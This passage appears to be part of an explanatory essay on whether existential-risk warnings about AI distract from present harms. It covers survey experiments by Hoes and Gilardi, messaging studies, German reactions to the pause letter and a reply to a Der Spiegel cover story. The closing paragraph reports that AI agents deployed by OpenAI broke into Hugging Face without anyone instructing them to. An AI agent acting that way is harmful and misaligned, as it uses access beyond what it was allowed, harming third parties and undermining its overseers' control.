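FLI replied that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and the concentration of economic power, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act and other measures against them. It said that present and future risks were not mutually exclusive. This answers the accusation of indifference but does not fully answer the objection about distraction, because compatible concerns can still compete for press coverage and lawmakers' time.

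Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw people's attention away from the harms AI already causes. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in style.

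Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. If the distraction objection held for these participants, those who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

The extinction headlines mostly did not distract people from AI's immediate harms. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment they also raised ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, so worry about one seems to have spilled over to the other. In the third, ratings for immediate harms rose by only 0.12 points, which was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses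 tested.

The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, this result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, did not reproduce it, and the change was a negligible 0.11 points in the other direction. Participants in every group of that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

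These results count against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. But the participants answered right after reading a handful of headlines, and a rating scale lets a person worry more about everything at once, while a legislature has a fixed number of sitting days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Alex Hanna and Bender had raised the concern about regulators' attention in an August 2023 opinion piece for Scientific American, where they accused AI companies of steering regulators toward "imaginary scenarios".

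Talk of extinction may not even be very effective at winning attention. After testing messages on 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that concern about AI grows more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They write that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement.

Germany in April 2023 is a small test of whether the letter distracted institutions, and the letter displaced very little there. No German politician had called for a moratorium, according to Spies, and the public debate was about topics such as the use of chatbots in schools and universities. Christoph Meinel, head of the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computer science institute in Potsdam, wanted Germans to put their energy into building AI systems before trying to regulate everything. The EU institutions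 were not keen on a pause either and carried on with the AI Act.

In the *Nürnberger Nachrichten*, Jungkunz compared the situation to Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to work and cannot stop it. Peter Dabrock, the Erlangen ethicist, did not believe the signatories were naive enough to expect programmers to close their laptops for six months. He read the appeal as a call to form alliances while people could still shape the technology. Most of the page was about fake news, so in this case the newspaper used the letter as an occasion to write about present harms.

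Germany's federal research ministry also funded a two-part project on the "systemic and existential risks" of AI. One part, described in KIT's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, ran from 2024 to 2025 and examined whether AI could escape human control.

The objection was still being made in Germany in March 2026, when the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin published *Forget the "killing machine"*, a reply to a *Der Spiegel* cover story that compared AI to the atomic bomb. The reply does not deal with the pause letter, but it makes the same complaint. It criticises *Der Spiegel* for lumping together language models, drones, fighter jets and robots while neglecting the software that already helps to decide who gets a loan or which posts stay online. It also objects that the reporters described AI-guided weapons at length without once using "autonomous weapons systems",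 the term under which states have been negotiating about them since 2014.

The reply also rests on the premise that machines do not act on their own, because people deploy them. The Hugging Face break-in, which became public a few months later, complicates that premise. People at OpenAI deployed the agents, and the company remains responsible for them, but nobody there told the agents to break into another company.
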